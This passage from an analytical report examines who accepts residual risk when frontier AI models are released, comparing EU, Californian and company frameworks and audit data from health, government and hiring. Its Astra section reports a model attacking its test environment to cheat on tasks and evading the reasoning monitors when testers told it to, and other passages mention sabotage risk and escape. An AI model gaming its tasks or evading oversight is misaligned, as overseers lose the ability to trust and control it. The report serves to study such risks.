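The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while others have to show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed. The Code's safety chapter covers "systemic risks", which include help with building weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of the public, and humans losing control of a model.

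Before releasing a model, a signatory must decide whether these risks are acceptable, both individually and together. It sets measurable limits in advance, tests the model against them, and adds a safety margin. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), the margin has to allow for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests did not reveal its full abilities, and that users get around its safeguards.

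Suppose a developer decides not to release any model that can break into more than 10% of a set of well-defended test networks, and its new model breaks into 8%. The developer can release the model if it uses no margin, but with a margin of three percentage points it must treat the result as 11%, and either add safeguards and assess the risk again or keep the model off the market. The Code leaves the size of the margin to the developer, and Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often fail to include one.

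The developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model. In it, the developer must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it reached the decision. Under the Code, developers should also assign responsibility within the company for systemic risk. For example, a board committee might supervise, the head of research might own the risk, a chief risk officer might monitor it, and an internal auditor might check everyone's work.

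A regulator with this report should be able to trace the acceptance of residual risks fairly well. The public gets much less, because a signatory has to publish only a summary, and only where necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks. The signatory may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to the AI news site TensorFeed, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must comply with it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more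 than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Under SB 53, a developer must explain in its framework how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and describe the internal governance that ensures this happens. But the law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or specify who should make the decision, so a developer could lawfully write that "senior management" decides.

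A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, and of any role outside evaluators had in them, when it releases a new model. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could ask for the redacted material later. The developer sends summaries of the risks from internal use to California's emergency services office, not to the public.

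The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the heaviest duties. The law may have a greater effect by turning a company's description of its own process into a promise the state can enforce, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the description vague.

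### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, responds to both sets of rules. Its section "Systemic risk acceptance determination" explains how the company judges residual risk. OpenAI sorts a model's abilities into tiers, considers how likely and how large the harm could be, and adds a safety margin. For example, OpenAI may treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out.

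If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", and OpenAI may deploy it. The company records why it found the risk acceptable and when that reasoning might no longer apply. OpenAI's framework doesn't identify who gives approval. Its section on responsibility names two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC for the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU Code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. The framework refers readers to an appendix of an older document for details of how deployment decisions work.

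That document is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still called "the foundation" of its approach when it announced the newer one. The 2025 framework is much clearer about authority. Staff first write a report on what the model can do. If the model crosses a threshold, they write another on the safeguards, including an assessment of the residual risk. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The group can ask for more evidence or recommend deployment, more safeguards, or a narrower release.

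"OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person he designates, makes the final decision. The appendix lists "accepting any residual risks" among leadership's duties. Few public documents from frontier developers use those words about an identifiable office. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

The advisory group has limited power. Leadership appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can make decisions without consulting the group. The appendix specifies that the group has no power to "filibuster". An adviser who thinks a release is too dangerous can say so in writing and use the company's procedure for raising concerns, but she can't stop the release. The board can stop it, but the framework doesn't require anyone to wait for the board before releasing a model.

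American federal agencies bar the owner of a system from accepting its risk. OpenAI's chief executive is about as close to a system owner as anyone could be, since he answers for the company's revenue as well as its safety. One argument for letting him accept the risk is that he also has the authority to refuse it, which many safety officers lack. But he can delegate the decision, and outsiders can't tell from the framework alone whether he has.

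### Risks that fall between the frameworks

The newer OpenAI framework's definition of severe harm includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework limits the term to events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

A model that could help someone attack a city's water supply and kill 300 people would pose a systemic risk under the newer framework, so OpenAI would have to decide whether that risk is acceptable. But the risk would be too small to meet the older framework's definition, and the older framework contains the procedure for accepting risks. OpenAI says its safeguards also deal with many smaller harms, and the advisory group may well consider this one, although the text doesn't require the group to do so.

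The gap is wider for manipulation. The newer framework lists it as a systemic risk but describes OpenAI's approach as exploratory, with a preference for monitoring after release over testing beforehand. The older Preparedness Framework excludes persuasion because persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm. Leadership makes the final decision on every release covered by that framework, so it presumably accepts the risk that a model will help someone run a campaign of political deception. But leadership may not receive a recommendation on that risk.

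OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the competitor. The rationale is that strict safeguards prevent fewer attacks when attackers can use the other model. But the total danger to the people exposed has still gone up, and each company can attribute the increase to the other.

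### The decision to release Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. The 2025 Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

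Two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated, "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development while it strengthened those safeguards. The safeguards had to stop criminals from using the model for serious attacks and the model from doing unauthorised damage by itself.

The announcement gives some of the evidence. In tests with prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. So Astra failed to refuse about 85 in every 1,000 of these difficult requests. Other safeguards, such as software that watches for misuse, should catch many of them, but the announcement doesn't give a percentage. If they caught 95%, a figure invented here for illustration, about 4 in 1,000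 requests would succeed. A risk acceptor needs this kind of overall success rate.

OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding computer systems. The predecessor tried this in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The result is impressive, but even zero attempts in 100 tests would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its technical report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to warn that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

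OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and Astra could sometimes evade them when testers told it to. OpenAI considered this trend serious, but it also found that Astra broke security restrictions less often overall.

These documents explain a fair amount about why OpenAI thought the release was safe enough. The announcement and the overview don't say who made the decision, whether the advisory group agreed, or how likely OpenAI thinks severe harm is. Both use "we" throughout. Readers have to infer that the chief executive or his delegate accepted the risk, assuming the company followed its framework.

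Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This decision is better evidence that the bar exists than any framework could be. To know how high the bar is, an outsider would have to compare the evidence on Astra with the evidence on the model that passed.

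### Reviews before training and internal use

Release is a late point to accept a risk, because a dangerous model can do damage during training or while only employees are using it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that far less is known about decisions on internal use than about decisions on public release, and cite researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack governance for internal use.

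OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict.

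OpenAI proposed that several senior managers review the safety case for each training run, and that any of them be able to veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report on the guidelines, lists the reviewers as the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Under the guidelines, the research executive in charge of the run should also answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this should count in their performance review. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time. OpenAI had started to put these ideas into practice but expected to revise them.

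If OpenAI carries this out, a safety manager will have more power over training than the advisory group has over release. One manager's objection could stop a run, but the chief executive can approve a release even if the whole advisory group objects. It isn't clear from the news report whether the chief executive could also overrule a veto on training. The arrangement also deals sensibly with the problem of many hands, because it makes one executive accountable for the run while letting others refuse it.

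OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, with a review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI isolates the model from other systems. Before staff use it widely, the company tests whether it behaves as intended, and before releasing it to the public, the company adds protection against misuse. A record of each review would contain up to three acceptances of different risks, much like the Pentagon's separate acceptances for tests and for service.

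OpenAI also announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Their protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors can tell the public things that OpenAI might leave out, but assessing a safeguard doesn't give them the authority to accept or refuse the risk.

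### Anthropic's policy and Risk Reports

Anthropic is more specific about who decides. The May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy left the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose job is to reduce catastrophic risk. Staff wrote reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. If the two decided to go ahead, they first had to send those reports, along with any internal and external feedback, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

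The officer's duties included approving decisions to train or deploy models, so the officer could block a decision by withholding approval. In October 2024, Anthropic publicly announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take the role, so a journalist or a court would know whom to ask. But a co-founder is hardly independent of the company's commercial success, and Kaplan also led the scientific work that the policy restricts.

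Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, no longer commits the company to pause unilaterally if it can't put adequate safeguards in place, as earlier versions did. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones might end up in the lead. In return, it promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months.

A Risk Report is broader than the system card that accompanies a single model. It describes what Anthropic's models can do, how they could cause a catastrophe, and which safeguards are in place, then explains how these fit together and estimates the overall risk. A company could release six models in a year, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, without ever having to justify the total increase. A report covering all of them makes the increase harder to overlook.

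In some circumstances, Anthropic's policy requires outside experts to review a Risk Report. Anthropic appoints the reviewers, who should have relevant expertise and no major conflicts of interest. They see the report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment of Anthropic's reasoning. This can give readers of the public version some assurance about the parts Anthropic removed, but they have to trust reviewers the company chose.

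An earlier example suggests that such reviews could be valuable. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, along with reviews by an internal team and by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Both reviews broadly agreed with the report's conclusion but criticised parts of its argument. Internal criticism like this almost never becomes public, and publishing it did Anthropic no obvious harm.

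Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report with redactions. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites the report as one of Anthropic's efforts to inform the public. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so under the 2025 rules he was one of the two people who accepted the risks of its models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* generally favors describing a developer's security in outline to everyone and in detail only to a government agency that asks. When judging residual risk, it is useful to ask whether a redaction hides how a safeguard works or how well it works. Details of how it works could help an attacker, while readers often need to know how well it works to judge the decision.

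### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as updated in 2025, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. When a model reaches one of the misuse levels, its developers write a safety case. The company makes the model generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance function" finds the safety case adequate.

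That phrase could refer to several bodies. The framework mentions an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind, as well as a compliance council at Google. A council that can reject a safety case has more power than OpenAI's advisory group, which can only recommend. The company publishes evidence and conclusions about how its models performed against the framework, but not which council considered a particular model, who sat on it or how they voted.

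Microsoft's February 2025 framework gives the decision to the "Executive Officers" responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. Staff give them the test results and a recommendation, which must make the case that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh any residual risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it securely.

The second of these is unusually direct in requiring someone to compare the benefits with the remaining risks, which OpenAI's procedure doesn't explicitly do. Its weakness is the word "delegates". An executive could delegate to a vice-president, who could delegate to the director whose team built the model. Each step might follow the company's rules, yet the person accepting the risk would be the one who most wants to release the model. In American federal practice, an authorising official can delegate the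 preparatory work but not the job of accepting the risk.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies intend to have both internal and external oversight, but each approaches it differently. The table compares these four developers on who makes the release decision and what the public can learn about it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
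| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the capability and safeguard reports | Staff who write the safety case | Staff who assess the model |
| Who decides on release | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 rules) | The "appropriate" governance body | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Who else can block it | The board, by reversing the decision | Either of the two, by withholding approval | Nobody the framework singles out | Nobody the framework singles out |
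| Is a named person public? | The chief executive, but not any delegate | Yes, both | No | No |
| Are reasons published? | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | In summary | In summary |
| Is dissent published? | Not routinely | In the 2025 pilot report, and in outside reviews | Not routinely | Not routinely |

The table describes the companies' own written rules, which they may follow well or badly. A board with the power to reverse a decision may never use it, and an executive at Microsoft may personally read every page. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies apply different thresholds in different ways, with some stopping a release when a threshold is reached and others adding safeguards. As a result, regulators and users can't easily compare two companies' decisions even when both have published their reasons. In aviation, by contrast, the American regulator decides how often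 a catastrophic failure is acceptable, so manufacturers don't each set their own limit.

### Reasons for keeping the decision secret

Security is the best reason for developers to withhold some details about their release decisions. If OpenAI published exactly which requests its monitors fail to catch, attackers would use the list. They would also use weaknesses found by outside testers if OpenAI disclosed them before fixing them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rightly allows redactions for safety.

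The commercial argument is weaker but has some merit. Details of a model's training or test results could help a rival copy it, and a developer that disclosed more than its competitors might lose business to companies that take less care. Rules that apply to every large developer reduce the second problem. Neither concern justifies hiding an estimate of the harm to third parties, who gain nothing from the company's trade secrets and would suffer if the estimate were wrong.

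The effect of publication on candour is harder to judge. A safety adviser who expects journalists to read her memo may leave out her worst fear, or phrase it so carefully that the chief executive misses it. Publishing every draft and argument would probably make the advice worse. But the adviser already knows that a court could demand the memo after a disaster, so secrecy protects her candour less than it seems to. A company could also publish the result of a vote without saying how each person voted.

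Critics object that outsiders can't check a decision when they see only the evidence the decision-maker chose to show them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Someone in that position may be sincere and still conclude that the acceptable level of risk is one that lets the company keep releasing models.

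Both sides have valid arguments about disclosing the technical evidence, and giving an agency or outside reviewer access to the full documents is a reasonable compromise. The case for keeping the decision itself secret is much weaker, because a short public notice of it would not help an attacker break in or a rival build a model. The notice could state, for example, that the chief executive accepted the risk of releasing a model on 2 September, that the advisory group had supported the release by six votes to two, that the company put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and that it would reconsider if its monitors missed more than a stated share of test attacks.

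If the probability is mostly guesswork, as the company might object, a wide range would show that. If the company can't give even a wide range, the public has good reason to know that someone accepted a risk of unknown size. A fairer objection is that a named employee could face threats, or take the blame for a failure that several colleagues helped to cause. That is a reason to name the chief executive, who is already a public figure and had the authority to refuse, instead of a delegate three levels down.

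### Giving government the power to refuse

In November 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the government should be able to block risky training. He also called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposed a general pause. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed some of its own training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

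This went further than Anthropic's position in June, when the company wanted the government to be able to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. Under its proposed framework, developers would test their models, show how they had reduced the risks, publish their findings and answer to an agency with authority to act (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, also from June, was more cautious. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading of that plan, finds that the government's evaluator could warn that a model was dangerous but could not stop the company from releasing it.

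A power to block training would come early enough to address risks that arise before release, such as a model breaking out of the company's own systems. It would also give a say to someone who doesn't profit from the model. But officials would have to judge systems that even the developers only partly understand, and an agency might refuse useful research because it would be blamed for an accident but get no credit for a medicine the research produced. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that his support for regulation had led to accusations of "regulatory capture", the charge that a leading company wants rules that hold back its smaller competitors.

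Six part-time reviewers needed three months to examine DeepMind's safety case, which covered only one kind of danger. A wait of 60 to 90 days would therefore be enough for a serious review only if the agency had more staff or the developer handed over its documents before the wait began.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the agency's failure to object counts as approval. If a developer needs a licence before training, an official must sign it, and the government accepts the remaining risk along with the company. If the agency can only step in to stop a training run, the run may go ahead because an official found the risk acceptable or because nobody reviewed it. After an accident, the developer would say the government had allowed the run, and the agency would say it had never approved it. Requiring the agency to give a written answer by a fixed date, with an official's name on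 it, would prevent that dispute.

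## Audits and ratings: how often acceptance is on record

Not every risk acceptance comes with a dated notice and a name, so researchers have counted other things instead, such as promises in company policies, hospital safety cases, entries in government inventories and published bias audits. Their figures give a rough idea of how often organisations keep the records that an acceptance ought to leave.

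### Twelve companies' frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated twelve AI companies' frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for a decent description with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. "We may" scores lower than "we will", because outsiders can't hold a company to something it only says it may do.

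Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores rate the commitments in each company's framework and don't measure how many of its release decisions the company documents.

Several of the criteria bear on who accepts a risk and who checks the decision.

| What the framework should contain | Higher scores | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| A protocol for deciding whether to go ahead | 75% at six companies | 10% at xAI and Cohere |
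| Designated owners of risks | Microsoft, 75% | 25% or less at nine companies |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | 0% at eight companies |
| A management committee for risk | G42, 90% | Median of 0% |
| Internal audit of risk management | Microsoft, 50% | 0% at seven companies |

The companies score much higher for describing how they decide than for naming someone to manage each risk. OpenAI scores 75% for its decision protocol but no more than 25% for risk owners, although its framework makes leadership responsible for "accepting any residual risks". A risk owner manages one kind of risk, such as cyberattacks, throughout a model's life, but may not be the person who accepts it. The decision protocol scores are therefore the better guide to acceptance, and ten of the twelve companies score at least 50% on them.

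Even a clear protocol may not specify how much risk the decision-maker can accept. All twelve companies score below 25% for defining their risk tolerance in terms outsiders could check. Microsoft earns its high score for risk owners by designating executives by role, not by name.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a written commitment doesn't prove a company follows it. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public report on a model, even though its framework included a commitment to share evaluation results. A company with a vague framework may also be careful in private. Grading only frameworks affects the ranking too. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers other evidence, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%.

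There are smaller reasons for caution too. The raters work for SaferAI, which helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third. The Anthropic policy they rated dates from May 2025, before the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

The ratings are probably most useful for spotting changes in wording. Google DeepMind's framework used to say that a safety case "will be updated" through further testing and revised threat models. Version 3.0 changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". Under the new wording, the company could accept a model's risk once and never formally reconsider it.

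### Safety cases in the English health service

Hospitals' files are more direct evidence of practice than companies' promises. In early 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent Freedom of Information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England for their paper *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. They asked how many digital tools each organisation used and how many of those had both safety cases required by the English standards, one from the manufacturer and one from the organisation using the tool.

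Of the 204 organisations that replied, 178 gave a total number of deployments, and these totals add up to 14,747. A product used at ten hospital trusts counts as ten deployments.

| Safety cases on file | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% |
| The manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| The deploying organisation's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations answered only some of the questions. Organisations had their own safety case for about 22% of deployments (17.3% plus 4.6%). For another 8.7%, they had only the manufacturer's reasoning, as the officer in the ambient scribe example would have if she had copied the supplier's figure.

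In the median organisation, 25.6% of tools had both safety cases, compared with 17.3% of all tools. The two figures differ because organisations vary in size. Suppose a small body has both safety cases for all 4 of its tools, while a large trust has them for 40 of its 400. The average across the two organisations is 55%, but only 44 of the 404 tools, or 11%, have both. The share of all tools is the better measure of patients' exposure because patients encounter individual tools.

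Oskrochi and colleagues conclude that more than 10,000 deployments lack any documented assurance. Organisations reported 5,982 of these, and the larger number assumes that the remaining deployments are no better or worse documented. The researchers also say that tools with neither document had no risk assessment, but their data don't show this. One organisation replied that suppliers should provide their safety case by default, but that it didn't record whether they did. In such cases the manufacturer may well have assessed the risk. A hospital has less excuse for being unable to find its own safety case, because nobody else would have written it.

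Some of the missing paperwork concerns old software. A council of clinical safety officers has argued that systems which have run without trouble for years probably pose less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that faults can stay hidden for a long time. A problem in the national breast screening system went undetected or uncorrected for nine years and affected 122,000 women. Years of use without reported trouble are some evidence of safety, but only if staff would have noticed the harm, and a missed screening invitation is easy to overlook.

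The study covers all kinds of digital tools, so the share for AI alone could be higher or lower. Organisations also disagreed about what to count. One trust reported 3 tools and another 1,115, and one respondent thought only its "five core" record systems qualified. Two of the researchers sell clinical safety services and would benefit if hospitals did more of this work, but the hospitals supplied the numbers.

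A safety case on file may still be poor. The researchers mention lightly edited templates and cases copied from other organisations. They counted reports but did not record who had signed them or the residual risk stated in them. Tavistock and Portman's *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems* (2025) is one trust's published reply to what appears to be the same request, and the questions in it are also about numbers of reports.

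Thirteen organisations had both safety cases for every tool. Eight were regional planning boards, which tend to use very few tools, but one was a trust that used 50.

### Public summaries of American medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether many medical devices may be sold, and the public can read summaries of the evidence. Researchers took the summaries for 1,012 AI devices that the FDA had reviewed by December 2024 and scored how much they disclosed about the AI's development and performance. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance. Scores rose by only about 0.9 points after the FDA issued principles of good practice in 2021.

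An American hospital considering the invented scan reader might therefore not find in the public summary that it misses 5% of cancers. FDA staff could still have seen that figure in the developer's full application and judged it acceptable. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* (2026) quotes researchers who make a similar point about a newer study. They caution that a lack of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", because manufacturers also give the agency information that clinicians can't read. They consider that lack of transparency a problem in itself.

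### Signatures and waivers in US agencies

Federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year, with exceptions for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and details that agencies may legally withhold. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), they answer extra questions about each high-impact system in full operation, such as whether they have tested it and whether people can appeal its results.

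In their 2025 lists, 41 federal agencies reported more than 3,600 AI uses, of which 445 were high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). More than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Some of these systems may still have had the safeguards, since an agency may have tested a system without reporting the test. The share may also have fallen since. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that several agencies updated their lists around the deadline of 3 April 2026. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine risk fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses.

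Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, reports that an impact assessment under OMB's memorandum M-25-21 must include the signature of an individual accepting the risk. If the benefits agency's chatbot counted as high-impact, someone would have to sign to accept the risk of its wrong answers as well as its leaks.

The public can't see that signature in the inventory. OMB asks agencies whether they have completed an impact assessment, but not who signed it or how much risk remained. The inventory also shows whether a system has an authorisation to operate, but not when the authorisation expires, so a reader can't tell whether it has lapsed. Agencies may replace the contact person's email address with a general one.

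Published waivers seem to be rare. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and found that the Department of Energy was one of the few with a waiver in use. The department had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it also classed the tool as not high-impact, which would make a waiver unnecessary. In Langevin's March 2026 comparison of four agencies, two had not disclosed whether they had any waivers and two expected to have none. OMB should know the total, because agencies must report each waiver to it within 30 days.

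A low number of waivers could mean that most agencies comply, or that agencies avoid the requirements by deciding that their systems aren't high-impact. The Department of Energy decided this in April about two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Brookings matched about 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists and found 32 that had lost their high-risk label, nine of them in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the 2025 lists also contain 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then ruled were not.

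Agencies often justified these rulings by arguing that the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that this is hard to judge, because such systems usually inform a human who then decides. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

Her test would cover more systems, including some that hardly matter, such as a program that summarises letters for a caseworker. Some of the relabelling is surely right, since an office assistant like Copilot seldom decides anyone's rights. But software that sorts threats for FBI field offices also lost its label, and that is harder to defend, because an agent who makes every final decision may still never get to a warning that the software ranked last.

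### A hiring law that employers apply to themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves a similar judgement to private employers. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission a bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human's conclusion.

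Suppose a chain of shops gets 1,000 applications and its software ranks them. Recruiters read only the top 50 and choose among them by interview. The chain might say that the ranking is only one factor and publish nothing. The software effectively rejected the other 950 applicants, who would probably disagree with the chain but can't know that they were ranked.

According to a summary by Deceptive Patterns (2024), a website about manipulative design, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the audits and notices. The resulting paper, *Null Compliance* (2024), explains that a missing audit may mean the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. It concludes that outsiders can't tell whether the law reduces discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every public audit report under the law and had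 found 44 by early November 2024. They couldn't calculate a compliance rate because they didn't know how many employers use these tools.

A regulator could find out more by asking employers directly, but the city's regulator did little of this. The New York State Comptroller examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the findings, reports that the city reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the right department.

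The regulator has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. These steps could reveal whether an employer was right to exclude itself. The city has a similar problem with its own AI because it relies on its agencies to report which tools they use (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026).

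An employer that fully complies with the law may still leave no record that anyone accepted the risk. A bias audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio of the two rates is 0.75. The employer has to publish that ratio, but none of its three duties requires anyone to state that 0.75 is acceptable or to sign off on it.

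### Comparing the counts

These studies examined different documents, so their percentages can't be ranked, but we can still compare what each study shows about the records and the people behind them.

| Where | What researchers counted | How many had it | Is a named risk acceptor part of the count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Frameworks with at least a moderate decision protocol | 10 of 12 | No, the frameworks mostly refer to offices |
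| English NHS | Deployments with the organisation's own safety case | About 22% | No |
| FDA-reviewed AI devices | Transparency of public summaries | 3.3 points out of 17 on average | No |
| US civilian agencies | Deployed high-impact uses with all the required risk information | Under 15% | No, the inventory has no field for one |
| New York employers | Published bias audit reports | 44 found, out of an unknown number due | No |

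None of these counts measures the share of deployments for which a particular person accepted a stated residual risk. The NHS study probably comes closest, because a clinical safety officer is supposed to sign off each safety case. Its 22% figure probably overstates the share of careful acceptances, since some of the documents were copies or templates. It could also miss acceptances that a hospital recorded elsewhere, such as in board minutes.

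An organisation may have decided to accept a risk without publishing a record of the decision. The manager of a federal programme may have signed an impact assessment that the agency keeps in its own files, and a developer's chief executive may have approved a release in a private memo. Neither outsiders nor the people exposed to the risk can distinguish these cases from ones in which the organisation never considered it.

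An auditor with access to the files could estimate how often acceptance is on record. The auditor could draw 100 of the 445 high-impact federal uses at random and, for each one in operation, ask for the page where someone signed to accept the risk. If all 100 were in operation and 20 had a signature beside a stated residual risk, the true share would probably be within eight percentage points of 20%. The auditor would also need a sample of the uses that agencies had ruled not to be high-impact, because those don't require a signature.

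## Accident investigations and a court verdict: who had accepted the risk

An auditor can find out whether someone signed a document, but often not what that person knew. After a fatal accident, investigators can interview the people involved and obtain emails and test data that would otherwise stay inside an organisation. Three such investigations and one jury trial show in unusual detail how organisations came to run risks that killed people. The British military aircraft in the first case had no AI, and the software involved in the crashes of two Boeing airliners followed fixed rules. Both cases are still relevant to AI because several organisations shared the decisions and each could assume that another had checked.

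### The Nimrod fire

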